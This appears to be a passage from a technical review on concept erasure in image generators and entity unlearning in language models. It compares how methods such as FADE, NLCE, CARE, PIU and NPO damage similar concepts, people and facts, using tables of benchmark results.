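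Other studies found less benefit from choosing a replacement carefully. Thakral and colleagues used the Concept Ablation method to replace "Welsh springer spaniel" with either "dog" or "English springer". The closer replacement improved the erasure, but accuracy on the five nearest breeds fell from 66.7% to 61.4%. The test covered only one target, and the English springer was itself one of those five breeds. Amara and colleagues replaced Van Gogh with "Post-Impressionism" and the internet character Grumpy Cat with "internet meme", and saw no consistent improvement in related pictures. Both replacements are broad categories, and broad categories also did badly in the tests by Bui and colleagues.

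### Training the model to keep its neighbours

Developers can also protect neighbours by including them in the training. FADE, the method that Thakral and colleagues propose, does this in four steps:

1. It generates pictures of every concept in a chosen list, such as all the breeds in a collection of dog photographs, and averages the image embeddings for each.
2. It selects the five concepts whose averages have the highest cosine similarity to the target's.
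3. It freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to them, which limits how much the model can change.
4. It trains these matrices with three losses at once.

The erasing loss makes the model's response to the target's name closer to its original responses to the neighbours than to its original response to the target:

max(0, D_neighbours − D_target + δ)

Here each D is an average squared distance between noise predictions, and δ is a margin, set to 1. A guidance loss pulls the response towards an empty concept. An adjacency loss penalises any change in the model's responses to the five neighbours, and has by far the largest weight in training. FADE therefore moves the target towards the neighbours while trying to preserve them.

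The nine targets were three dog breeds, three flowers and three birds. For each one, a classifier trained on generated pictures checked whether the target had disappeared and whether its five nearest neighbours were still recognisable. The table gives averages over the nine targets.

| Method | Pictures without the target | Five nearest neighbours recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 100.0 | 21.4 |
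| UCE | 99.4 | 44.8 |
| Receler | 100.0 | 1.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 62.6 | 68.9 |
| SPM | 69.7 | 77.9 |
| FADE | 99.9 | 93.3 |

FADE had trained on these same five neighbours, so the results show that it can protect concepts on its list. The comparison also favours FADE because the team gave UCE, which accepts a list of concepts to preserve, only the general category, such as "dog", and not the five neighbours.

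Thakral and colleagues also tested concepts outside FADE's list by extending the evaluation to the 100 nearest classes for each target, 95 of which FADE had not trained on. Accuracy stayed above 75%, which suggests that the protection generalises, but the flower collection has only 102 classes, so the 95 include almost every other flower, however different from the target. The hardest cases are the closest neighbours left off the list, and accuracy among the ten nearest classes was lower for those more similar to the target.

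On the ten dissimilar classes, FADE reduced average accuracy on the other classes from 88% to 87%, while ESD reduced it to 66%. Protecting close neighbours therefore did not shift the damage to distant concepts.

People judged the results less favourably than the classifier did. Forty participants looked at pictures of the same nine targets and their three closest neighbours. They judged that FADE had erased the target in 51.9% of cases and that its pictures of neighbours were correct in 69.6%. For SPM, the figures were 40.8% and 61.7%. FADE still did better on both, but its near-perfect erasure score seems to depend partly on the classifier. Some participants may also have had trouble telling similar breeds and birds apart.

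Protecting concepts similar to the target can make the target reappear. Amara and colleagues erased "cat" and added similar animals, such as the tiger and the panther, one by one to the set of concepts the method should retain. Pictures of the similar animals improved but did not fully recover, and cats gradually reappeared. Adding unrelated concepts, such as a house and a boat, did not repair the damage to the similar animals. FADE avoided this trade-off in its own classifier tests, perhaps because its erasing loss still requires a minimum distance from the original target.

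### Protecting neighbours without training

Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) propose NLCE, an erasure method that requires no training, in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. NLCE looks for neighbours of the erased concept in a large outside list, such as Wikipedia article titles. It keeps candidates with text embeddings similar to the concept's, removes abstract or obscure ones, and ranks the rest by visual similarity in CLIP.

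NLCE then changes the cross-attention matrices with the operator

P = I − βP_target + γP_neighbours P_target

The first two terms remove directions associated with the target, as in the projection described earlier, and β sets the strength of the removal. The last term adds back some of the removed part that lies along the neighbours' directions.

Suppose the target and its only neighbour each have one direction, with a cosine of 0.8, and β and γ are both 1. Plain projection would reduce the neighbour's strength along its own direction from 1 to 0.36. The last term restores it to 1, but the embedding keeps a shift of 0.48 perpendicular to that direction. The target's own embedding becomes 0.8 times the neighbour's, so NLCE also turns the target into something similar, much as AGE and FADE do.

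NLCE then removes any remaining traces in two further stages while the model generates a picture. It first finds the parts of the picture that still respond to the target's words and weakens the connection there. It then sets the internal features to zero wherever the response exceeds a threshold.

The team erased two flowers and two dog breeds, one at a time, and then ten dog breeds at once. The table gives the percentage of pictures that a classifier recognised, with the original model at 100% throughout. GLoCE is an earlier method that edits only the part of the picture where the target appears. The ESD results are for a version that retrains only the cross-attention layers.

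| Method | One target: target | One target: other classes | Ten dogs: targets | Ten dogs: other breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.0 | 62.4 | 24.8 | 35.6 |
| UCE | 9.0 | 56.4 | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| SPM | 13.0 | 64.8 | 43.2 | 58.1 |
| GLoCE | 59.0 | 76.4 | 78.0 | 78.3 |
| NLCE | 7.0 | 80.3 | 26.8 | 91.9 |

In tests with a single target, Shi and colleagues found that NLCE preserved the other classes best on average and erased the target more thoroughly than most rival methods. These tests covered all the remaining breeds or flowers in each collection, unlike FADE's main test. The team took NLCE's neighbours from the outside list and did not tune it on a fixed set of test neighbours, although a well-known breed could appear in both the list and the test. The preservation score averages over classes near to and distant from the target, so it could hide a large loss for the two or three breeds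 most like it.

NLCE preserved other breeds better after erasing ten than after erasing one. This is probably because, with several targets, NLCE first checks which of them match the prompt and applies only their edits. A prompt for an unrelated breed may then trigger no edit at all. If so, much of the protection comes from recognising when no edit is needed, and the neighbours at greatest risk are those whose names or embeddings are close enough to a target to trigger its edit by mistake.

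## What happens to similar people when one person is erased from an image generator?

Erasing one person from an image generator usually degrades its images of similar people somewhat more than its images of random people, but the difference depends heavily on the erasure method. The most common test can't show this difference because it reports one average over 100 celebrities. The evidence comes from a few studies that score similar people separately or report results for each person. These studies use Stable Diffusion 1.4 except where noted.

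### The standard celebrity test

The 2024 paper that introduced MACE also introduced a celebrity test that later studies have adopted. The developer erases one or more celebrities, then prompts the altered model for those people and for 100 others. The GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a classifier trained on about 2,300 famous faces, names the person in each picture. If Aₑ is the share of pictures in which it recognises the erased people and Aᵣ the share for the retained people, the overall score is their harmonic mean:

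H = 2(1 − Aₑ)Aᵣ / ((1 − Aₑ) + Aᵣ)

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran this test with one, five and ten erased celebrities. Its method retrains only the text encoder. A second network learns to distinguish prompts that name the target from matching prompts that don't, while the encoder learns to make the two indistinguishable. Another loss keeps the embeddings of the matching prompts close to their original values.

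With TEA, the detector recognised the erased people in fewer than 1% of pictures. It recognised the retained people in 89.8% of pictures from the original model, 89.7% after one erasure and 82.6% after ten.

The average covers 25 pictures of each of the 100 retained people, so a person who becomes completely unrecognisable lowers it by only about 0.9 points. The drop of 7.2 points after ten erasures means 180 fewer recognisable pictures. This could happen if eight people became completely unrecognisable while the other 92 stayed the same, or if everyone lost just under two recognisable pictures. The overall score H would be about 90% in both cases.

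Separate results for each of the 100 people would help, and the pictures needed already exist. But 25 pictures per person are enough to detect only large losses. If a model draws someone recognisably 90% of the time, the measured rate will typically vary by about 6 percentage points by chance alone. The people to erase were also selected without regard to resemblance. The ten erased celebrities run alphabetically from Adam Driver to Anne Hathaway, so the retained group may contain few people who look like them.

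Another problem is that a picture without a face counts as a successful erasure. Farashah and colleagues found a face in only 66% to 74% of the pictures ESD produced for erased celebrities, and in 71% of AdvUnlearn's after one erasure, so part of these two methods' apparent success comes from not drawing a face. At least 96.8% of TEA's pictures contained a face, as did more than 98% of those from UCE and GLoCE.

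GLoCE kept accuracy on retained people close to the original level even after ten erasures, but the detector still recognised the erased people in 5.2% of pictures. An attack that optimises prompts with full access to the model also recovered erased celebrities in 38% of attempts against GLoCE, compared with 4% against TEA. Some of GLoCE's advantage for retained people may therefore come from weaker erasure.

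### Similar celebrities compared with random ones

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, erased 50 celebrities one at a time, balancing the set by gender and ethnicity. After each erasure, they tested the model on 15 random celebrities and on the five that ChatGPT listed as most similar to the erased one. They generated 30 pictures per prompt and again used the GIPHY detector to check whether each picture showed the right person.

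The table gives percentages of pictures. Forget-Me-Not fine-tunes the model to ignore the target's name. The team ran it on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

| Model | Target not recognised | Random celebrities recognised | Similar celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.4 | 10.3 | 78.7 | 82.2 |
| Concept Ablation | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.2 |
| ESD | 96.8 | 78.1 | 68.6 |
| UCE | 99.7 | 86.6 | 81.4 |
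| MACE | 97.3 | 89.9 | 89.5 |
| Original 2.1 | 9.5 | 81.7 | 84.4 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 22.0 | 69.8 | 67.5 |

Both original models did better on similar celebrities than on random ones, but every erasure method left the similar group less recognisable than the random group. With ESD, accuracy on similar celebrities went from 3.5 points above the random group to 9.5 points below it, a relative loss of 13 points. The relative loss was 8.7 points with UCE, 5.9 with Concept Ablation, 5.0 with Forget-Me-Not and 3.9 with MACE.

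Three of the methods made random celebrities more recognisable than in the original model, which is hard to attribute to erasure. This may be partly because each method's code generates pictures differently. Concept Ablation, for example, uses more denoising steps. Comparing the two groups under the same method avoids most of this problem, so the relative losses are better evidence than the raw changes.

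MACE erased its targets about as thoroughly as ESD and did far less harm to similar people, so erasing a person does not have to cause a large loss for similar people. However, the people in the similar group may not look like the targets. ChatGPT chose them from names and may have relied on profession or fame as much as on appearance.

### Bruce Lee and Tom Cruise

In *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026) compare their method, CARE, with an earlier one, AdaVD, and report results for individual people. Both methods work while the model generates a picture and leave its weights unchanged.

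In each cross-attention layer, every word of the prompt has a value, a list of numbers that the layer passes on to the picture. AdaVD records the value t of the target's name. When a new prompt contains a word with value v, it computes

v′ = v − δ (t · v / t · t) t

This is the projection described earlier, multiplied by a gate δ that is close to zero unless v and t point in similar directions. But the t for "Bruce Lee" contains features that all faces share as well as those specific to Lee, and AdaVD removes both.

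CARE therefore changes the direction it removes. It records the values of a few retained people, six by default, as the rows of a matrix B, and replaces t in the projection with

d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

where M is the number of retained people, I the identity matrix and γ a setting that controls how much they matter. The inverse matrix shrinks the parts of t that the retained people share and leaves the other parts relatively large. If γ is very large, CARE becomes AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, CARE stops changing any value that is a combination of the values in B.

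A small example with invented numbers shows who benefits. Suppose that the first entry of each value represents faces in general, the second represents features distinctive to the target, and the third represents features the target lacks. The retained people have an average squared strength of 0.8 in the first entry and nothing in the second, and γ is 0.2. Then the target's value (0.8, 0.6, 0) gives d = (0.8, 3, 0), which points mostly towards the distinctive features. With the gate fully open, the two methods move each person's value by these distances:

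| Person | Value | Shift with AdaVD | Shift with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Look-alike | (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| Unrelated person | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.21 |

CARE alters both the look-alike and the unrelated person less than AdaVD does, but the unrelated person benefits proportionally more. The look-alike changes 1.3 times as much as the unrelated person with AdaVD and 2.7 times as much with CARE. A method can therefore reduce the average damage while spreading what remains less equally.

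The team erased three celebrities one at a time and used FID to measure how much the pictures of four others changed after each erasure. Each cell lists the number for AdaVD first, then the one for CARE.

| Erased person | Bruce Lee | Marilyn Monroe | Melania Trump | Anne Hathaway | Tom Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | – | 6.68 → 3.29 | 5.08 → 4.37 | 6.39 → 5.07 | 13.11 → 5.89 |
| Marilyn Monroe | 7.88 → 5.92 | – | 4.46 → 4.36 | 5.43 → 5.01 | 9.33 → 4.53 |
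| Melania Trump | 7.32 → 6.33 | 6.86 → 4.06 | – | 6.52 → 6.85 | 5.74 → 4.38 |

When AdaVD erased Bruce Lee, the pictures of Tom Cruise, the only other man in the test, changed about twice as much as those of the three women. That comparison covers only four people, and erasing someone did not always affect people of the same gender most. When AdaVD erased Marilyn Monroe, the pictures of both men changed more than those of the other two women. Pictures of Cruise were not always the most affected, since they changed least when AdaVD erased Melania Trump.

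CARE reduced the change in 11 of the 12 cases and removed all three targets more thoroughly, as measured by CLIP score. The exception was Anne Hathaway when Melania Trump was erased. Upman and colleagues attribute this to how much Melania Trump's representation overlaps with those of the retained people. The example above shows how a retained person who shares a target's distinctive features could benefit less from CARE, but one case is not enough to confirm that this happened to Hathaway.

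These FID values measure how much the pictures changed, but a changed picture can still show the right person. After AdaVD erased Lee, the CLIP score for Cruise was 31.10, compared with 31.12 in the original model. In a smaller run, the team made CARE so protective that Lee remained as recognisable as before by CLIP score. Cruise's pictures still had an FID of 4.09, so values around 4 may reflect little harm.

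Including the target's look-alikes among the retained people in B can weaken the erasure. When the team used people related to Lee, his CLIP score after erasure was 22.88, compared with 17.19 for the default set. The FID for Cruise was also worse, at 9.98 instead of 6.53. If the retained people share the target's distinctive features, CARE protects those features too, much as protecting similar animals brought back the erased cat in EraseBench.

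### Measuring the faces of similar people

CLIP scores and FID respond to clothing and backgrounds as well as faces. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) measured the faces directly with ArcFace in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*.

They erased eight celebrities one at a time: the politicians Barack Obama and Joe Biden, the technology executives Elon Musk and Bill Gates, the footballers Lionel Messi and Cristiano Ronaldo, and the actors Bradley Cooper and Scarlett Johansson. For each target, they hand-picked four "adjacent" people based on related meaning and the CLIP similarity of generated pictures. Obama's adjacent people were Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln, and Musk's were four other technology executives.

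The team also checked which of 100 celebrities' names were closest to each other in the model's text encoder. Obama's nearest neighbour was Michelle Obama (cosine similarity 0.574), followed by Biden (0.394). Michelle Obama may have been the most exposed to damage, but she was not among the people tested. Every adjacent person has the same gender as the target, and most share the target's profession, so the results cannot separate the effects of appearance, gender and occupation.

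Counterfactual feature steering uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that expands each hidden state into a much longer list of features, most of them zero. This is an attempt to separate features that the model stores in superposition. The method then works as follows:

1. It averages the features over prompts that name the target and over all other prompts, and keeps the 48 features that best distinguish the two groups.
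2. It computes the direction u, of length 1, from the average μ of the other prompts to the average of the target's prompts.
3. For each word of a new prompt, with features z, it computes α = max(0, (z − μ) · u).
4. It subtracts αu from the features and converts the change back into a change in the hidden state.

The maximum in step 3 leaves a word unchanged if its features already lie on the side of the other prompts. Plain projection lacks this safeguard, which probably explains why CLIP became less accurate on men when Haruna and colleagues applied it.

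To measure harm, the team generated each picture before and after erasure with the same prompt and random seed. The drift of a face is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its ArcFace embeddings in the two pictures. The face gap in the table is the target's average drift minus that of the adjacent people, so higher is better. The other columns give the relative drop in CLIP score at each method's full strength. "Others" covers the adjacent people and nine general prompts, such as "businessman".

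| Method | Face gap | CLIP drop: target | CLIP drop: others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual feature steering | 0.636 | 0.306 | 0.011 |
| UCE | 0.543 | 0.235 | 0.037 |
| SAeUron | 0.300 | 0.450 | 0.255 |
| ESD | 0.138 | 0.394 | 0.132 |
| One-Step | 0.136 | 0.438 | 0.337 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.093 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Concept Steerers | −0.077 | 0.479 | 0.447 |

To measure the face gap, the team set each rival method with adjustable strength to the level that gave its best CLIP score. At that setting, Concept Steerers, which subtracts a fixed amount of the target's direction from every word, almost matched the new method by CLIP, with a net score of 0.279 against 0.296. But its face gap was negative, meaning that it changed the faces of adjacent people more than the target's. SAeUron and One-Step often left no detectable face in pictures of the target, so their face results are less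 reliable.

In a separate check of the new method, target faces had an average similarity of 0.160 to their original versions, and adjacent faces 0.760. When the original model drew the same celebrity from different prompt templates, the similarity was between about 0.15 and 0.66. The erasure therefore changed adjacent faces less than a new prompt normally would, although the pictures from before and after the erasure shared a seed, which makes them more alike. The sample was small, with 38 target faces and 56 adjacent ones, and ArcFace found no face in 20.8% of the target pictures. The original versions also came from the model rather than from photographs, so if the model could not draw a celebrity well before the erasure, a large change in the face is weak evidence that it forgot that person.

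Another comparison suggests that the sparse features protect similar people. When Shivam and colleagues applied the same one-sided projection directly to the hidden states, it erased the targets about equally well, but the similarity of adjacent faces fell from 0.848 to 0.722. The CLIP measure of damage hardly differed (0.0065 and 0.0078), so a study that relied on CLIP would have missed most of this harm.

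The study shows that a method can erase one celebrity and leave similar ones largely intact. Its face measure covers only the erased people and those similar to them, so the study does not establish whether erasure degrades images of similar people more than those of dissimilar people.

### Replacing one face with another

Some generators take a face as input instead of a name. Arc2Face, for example, receives an ArcFace embedding of a person's photograph and generates new pictures of that person. Developers can erase someone from it by training it to generate a different person whenever it receives the target's embedding.

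Hernandez Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, retrain the cross-attention layers that respond most to identity. If cₜ is the target's embedding, cᵣ the replacement's and ε the original model's noise prediction, the altered model learns to respond to cₜ with

ε(cᵣ) − η [ε(cₜ) − ε(cᵣ)]

The first term produces the replacement, and the second pushes the picture further from the target. A separate loss keeps the model's responses to other people unchanged.

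The team erased 50 people, one at a time. The average similarity between generated pictures of the target and real photographs of them fell from 0.78 to 0.31, while for retained people it fell from 0.75 to 0.72. A rival method, WID, removed the targets about equally well but reduced the similarity for retained people to 0.44. Without the loss that protects other people, pictures of retained people had a similarity of 0.229 to their own photographs and 0.395 to the replacement's, so the model had begun to draw the replacement whichever person it was given.

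*The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* tested which person works best as the replacement for an erased one, using a small adapter that changes the embedding before it reaches Arc2Face. The 30 people to erase came from the 0.5% of CelebA identities with the closest neighbours, and each replacement was one of the target's three nearest neighbours. A picture counted as a match for a person if that person was the closest of seven candidates and the similarity exceeded a threshold.

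| Replacement | Average similarity to target | Target still recognised (%) | Replacement's own pictures recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest of the three | 0.869 | 51.9 | 53.9 |
| Middle | 0.340 | 2.6 | 92.2 |
| Least similar | 0.287 | 0.0 | 94.3 |

The study presents this as evidence against earlier work that favoured nearby replacements, including PIU (Proximity-guided Identity Unlearning), but the two studies largely agree. PIU picks a replacement at random from people with a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to the target, rather than choosing the nearest person, and Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues warn that closer replacements weaken the erasure. When they raised the replacement's similarity to the target from 0.1 to 0.3, images of the target generated after erasure became more similar to the target's real photographs, with the score rising from 0.289 to 0.463.

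They also fit the results for objects, because a nearly identical face is like the synonyms that erased little in Bui and colleagues' tests.

The nearest replacement may have failed partly because of errors in the data. Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that two photographs in CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, almost always show the same person if their similarity is above 0.6. The nearest replacements had an average similarity of 0.869, compared with 0.340 for the middle ones. These figures compare averages of many photographs, which tends to raise the similarity, but some of the nearest replacements could still be the target under a second label. This would explain why the generated pictures split almost evenly, with 51.9% matching the target and 48.0% the replacement. If so, the risk with genuine look-alikes may be closer to the 2.6% in the middle row.

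The complete success in the last row also depends on how the study counts matches. With the least similar replacement, the generated pictures had a median similarity to the target of 0.23, above the threshold of 0.1465, so most of them would still match the target in a one-to-one comparison. The study counts them as forgotten because they were more similar to the replacement than to the target.

### Is the replacement person harmed?

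Recognition of the replacement person's own pictures was only 53.9% when the replacement was the target's nearest neighbour. This suggests serious harm, but the study gives no result for the unaltered model. If two people look almost identical, or are the same person under two labels, a recogniser would confuse them before any erasure. The missing baseline also affects the comparison between the target's three nearest neighbours and three random people. The model drew the neighbours recognisably about 80% of the time and the random people about 98%, whichever replacement the study used, but part of that gap may have existed before the erasure.

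A less similar replacement avoids this loss of recognition but exposes the replacement person to misuse. With the least similar replacement, all 710 generated pictures with a detected face matched the replacement person instead of the target. Anyone who tried to make fake pictures of the erased person would then get fake pictures of someone who never agreed to be involved. This redistribution becomes more complete as the erasure improves. *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* acknowledges the risk and recommends using a synthetic face or a person who has consented.

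### Who appears when the prompt names nobody?

Erasing celebrities could also change how the model draws people in general. Wei and colleagues compared pictures for prompts about "a person" with pictures for the same prompts about "a man" or "a woman". Their gender score is

B = average of [sim(person, man) − sim(person, woman)]

where sim is the CLIP similarity between two pictures. A positive score means that the default person looks more like the men. Two similar scores compare White people with Black and Asian people. These are the results after erasing celebrities:

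| Model | Men over women | White over Black | White over Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.4 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.006 | 0.039 | 0.028 |
| ESD | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| UCE | 0.002 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| MACE | 0.010 | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| Original 2.1 | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.042 |

ESD and MACE roughly doubled the gender score, while UCE and Forget-Me-Not lowered it. Concept Ablation raised both ethnicity scores, and Forget-Me-Not lowered both. Wei and colleagues write that ESD consistently amplifies gender and ethnic bias, but its ethnicity scores are no higher than the original model's for any of the benchmark's five types of target, which range from objects to logos.

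These shifts are small, at most 0.008 for the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and are reported without error ranges. The gender score uses 15 sets of prompts with ten pictures each, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The scores also provide little evidence about demographic peers, because they average over the erasure of ten celebrities whom the team balanced by gender and ethnicity. If erasing a woman made the default person look more male and erasing a man did the opposite, the two effects could cancel out. Separate scores for erased women and erased men would show whether this happens.

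## Which other entities does a language model forget when it unlearns one?

A language model that unlearns one person or topic usually forgets closely related material more than other material, but it can also forget a good deal that has no obvious connection to the target. How much it forgets depends heavily on the unlearning method and on when the developer stops the training.

As in the entanglement experiment, methods can be compared fairly only when each has made the model forget the target to the same degree. Comparing two neighbours within one unlearned model already meets this condition. How well the model knew each neighbour before unlearning also matters, because it cannot lose facts it didn't know and may easily lose those it knew only weakly.

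### Fictitious authors

An early benchmark, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), used fictitious people, which let the team control everything the model knew about them. The team had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. They fine-tuned two language models on all 200 and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Afterwards they tested each model on the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts.

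One of their methods was gradient ascent on the forget set. Another, gradient difference, adds normal training on the retain set. It minimises

−L(forget set) + L(retain set)

where L is the average loss. When Llama-2-7B unlearned 10 authors with gradient difference, its answers got worse fastest on the other fictitious authors and more slowly on real authors, and hardly changed on world facts. All three results come from the same model, so the amount of forgetting is equal.

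The fictitious authors lost the most even though the training was meant to protect them. That protection was limited because the method drew only one retained question for every question the model had to forget, or about 1,000 draws from 3,800 retained questions over five rounds of training.

Resemblance may not be the only reason for this order. The model learnt about all the fictitious authors in the same short fine-tuning and in the same format, but it learnt about real authors in its original training. Recently learnt facts may be easier to disturb, whatever they are about. The team also did not match the three sets by how well the model had learnt them before the unlearning. None of the methods achieved effective forgetting by the team's standard, which compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the erased authors.

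### How each method reaches the neighbours

Gradient ascent harms neighbours by changing the features they share with the target. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that in a simple classifier the gradient stays about the same size even after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer. Further steps therefore keep changing the shared features, although there is little left to forget. In the paper's tests on the fictitious authors, general performance soon collapsed and the model produced gibberish.

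Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), minimises the average over the forget set of

(2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model currently gives to the unwanted answer, p₀ is the original model's probability, and β is a setting. The gradient of this loss is the one from gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

w = 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β)

At the start, p equals p₀, so w is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, w falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as at the start, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. With β = 0.1, w is still 0.89 and 0.77 at those points, so NPO behaves much more like gradient ascent.

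For a single example, NPO changes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent but takes smaller steps as the model forgets. It still harms a neighbour that shares features with the target, but the harm slows once the model has forgotten the target. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps with gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number with NPO.

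Retain-set training counteracts the damage by continuing normal training on examples the model should keep. This conflicts with forgetting if a retained example is close to the target. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) explains that a small training step on a retained example also lowers the loss on the target if their gradients point the same way. Protecting the neighbours that most need it therefore also does the most to undo the erasure. In Sondej and Yang's example of capital cities, training on "Madrid" would also help restore "Paris".

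Some training on the retain set can nevertheless improve forgetting. Zhang and colleagues used NPO to make a model unlearn 20 fictitious authors, and measured forgetting by the model's similarity to one that had never seen those authors. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved both forgetting and general performance, but raising it to 5 made forgetting worse again. The researchers suggest that the retained examples preserve the form of a normal answer while NPO removes the facts.

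### Neighbours chosen from Wikipedia

A developer who wants to protect a target's neighbours first has to decide who they are. For *Opt-Out*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) chose 20 targets from the most popular Wikipedia pages. Each target's neighbours were the 10 people with the most viewed pages over three years, among those whose pages linked to the target's page and were linked from it. Many people were neighbours of more than one target, which left 144 different people. GPT-4o turned the pages into about 650 questions and answers per person.

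The team unlearned five of the targets one at a time and averaged the results. The table shows scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where higher forget quality means more thorough forgetting. Retain quality combines scores on neighbours with scores on general instructions.

| Method | Forget quality | Retain quality | Average of eight general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.5 | 51.2 | 64.7 |
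| Gradient ascent | 70.9 | 0.0 | 33.8 |
| NPO | 89.7 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 77.1 | 45.7 | 61.5 |
| NPO with retain set | 82.6 | 46.6 | 62.8 |
| Opt-Out | 87.8 | 46.6 | 63.3 |

Without a retain set, both gradient ascent and NPO ruined the model. Scores on general benchmarks collapsed too, so the retain quality scores of zero do not show that unlearning damaged neighbours more than everything else. Retain quality is also a harmonic mean of six scores, so it falls to zero if any one of them does.

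Opt-Out adds a penalty to NPO and retain-set training. The penalty grows with the Wasserstein distance between the new weights and the original ones, which measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution of weights into the other. Opt-Out retained as much knowledge as NPO with a retain set and forgot slightly more of the target. Replacing the Wasserstein distance with the simpler Manhattan distance raised retain quality to 50.9, but forget quality was only 47.0, barely above the original model's. That version preserved knowledge of neighbouring entities mainly because it hardly unlearned the target.

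Choi and colleagues also compared retain sets with and without the neighbours. When the retain set contained only general instructions, forget quality and benchmark scores were similar, averaged over five methods, but retain quality was clearly worse. The test questions were the tenth of the neighbour questions that the team had held back from training. They probably concern the same people as the training questions. If so, the result shows that training protects neighbours included in the retain set, but people left out of it could still be at risk.

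*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from neighbour data in a similar comparison. Replacing this data with the generic Wikipedia text used by an earlier method lowered neighbour scores from 0.584 to 0.564 with one unlearning method and from 0.616 to 0.603 with another. Forgetting scores changed by less than 0.006.

A Wikipedia link between two people shows that they are connected, for example by a marriage or an election, but not that a model represents them similarly. Two novelists with similar careers might have similar representations in the model even if neither page mentions the other. Choosing the most viewed pages also favours people about whom the model has learned a lot, and unlearning may damage that knowledge less than it damages knowledge of an obscure relative or colleague.

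Other methods use similarity more directly. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes training more often on the retained examples most vulnerable to damage, using closeness to the forgotten examples as a guide. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) use a knowledge graph, a database of entities and their relations, to collect facts linked to the target, then keep the ten closest in meaning. Their method, NEDS, trains the model on these ten facts while NPO removes the target.

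*GONE* tests retention mainly with facts chosen to be unrelated to the erased one. If the model must forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, for example, it should still know his birthplace. On Llama-3-8B, NEDS removed the target facts completely and scored 0.698 on the unrelated ones, compared with 0.728 for the original model. NPO scored 0.938 on the unrelated facts but only 0.635 on forgetting, so the comparison does not establish which method does less damage. Lost knowledge also cannot explain why NPO scored higher than the original model on the unrelated facts.

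Dahal and colleagues kept only questions that the original model could answer. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* likewise includes an entity only if the model scores at least 0.5 on each of three tests. These checks exclude entities the model doesn't know, but an entity it barely knows can still pass alongside one it knows thoroughly.

### How far the damage spreads

In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) measured damage at different distances from the target for 100 forget sets. They took passages from Wikipedia articles, used a small text-embedding model to sort them into 10 clusters by meaning, and drew 10 forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. After unlearning one set, they tested the model on that set, on other passages from the same cluster and on passages from the other nine clusters.

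The study's main measure was perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely words. Gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct raised perplexity to 5.20 times its original value on the forget set, 3.80 times on the same cluster and 2.42 times on other clusters. The average damage followed this order for both models and all three unlearning methods tested.

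The amount of forgetting varied greatly between methods. Gradient ascent raised perplexity on the forget set to 12.85 times its original value on the other model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. NPO and UNDIAL, which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions, reached only 1.05 to 1.65 times. Because these two methods caused so little forgetting, their smaller collateral damage is not evidence that they are more selective.

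To allow for this, Su and colleagues divide the damage by the forgetting:

ρ = log(perplexity ratio of the tested passages) / log(perplexity ratio of the forget set)

A ρ of 0 means no collateral damage, and 1 means as much damage as on the target. Calculated from the average ratios, ρ for gradient ascent on Llama is about 0.81 for the same cluster and 0.54 for the others. Much of the damage therefore had little to do with the topic. This calculation adjusts for unequal forgetting, but the methods might compare differently if they had all forgotten equally, since ρ may change as training continues.

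Su and colleagues also tested whether higher perplexity meant lost knowledge. They wrote multiple-choice questions about the passages and gave them to the Llama models before and after gradient ascent.

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same cluster | 3.49 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other clusters | 2.31 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

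The original model knew the three groups about equally well, so prior knowledge is unlikely to explain the order. But accuracy fell by 3.6 points on the same cluster and 2.9 on the others, a much smaller difference than in perplexity. The study reports no error ranges for this difference. After unlearning, the model still answered more than half of the questions about the forget set, even though its perplexity there had risen fivefold.

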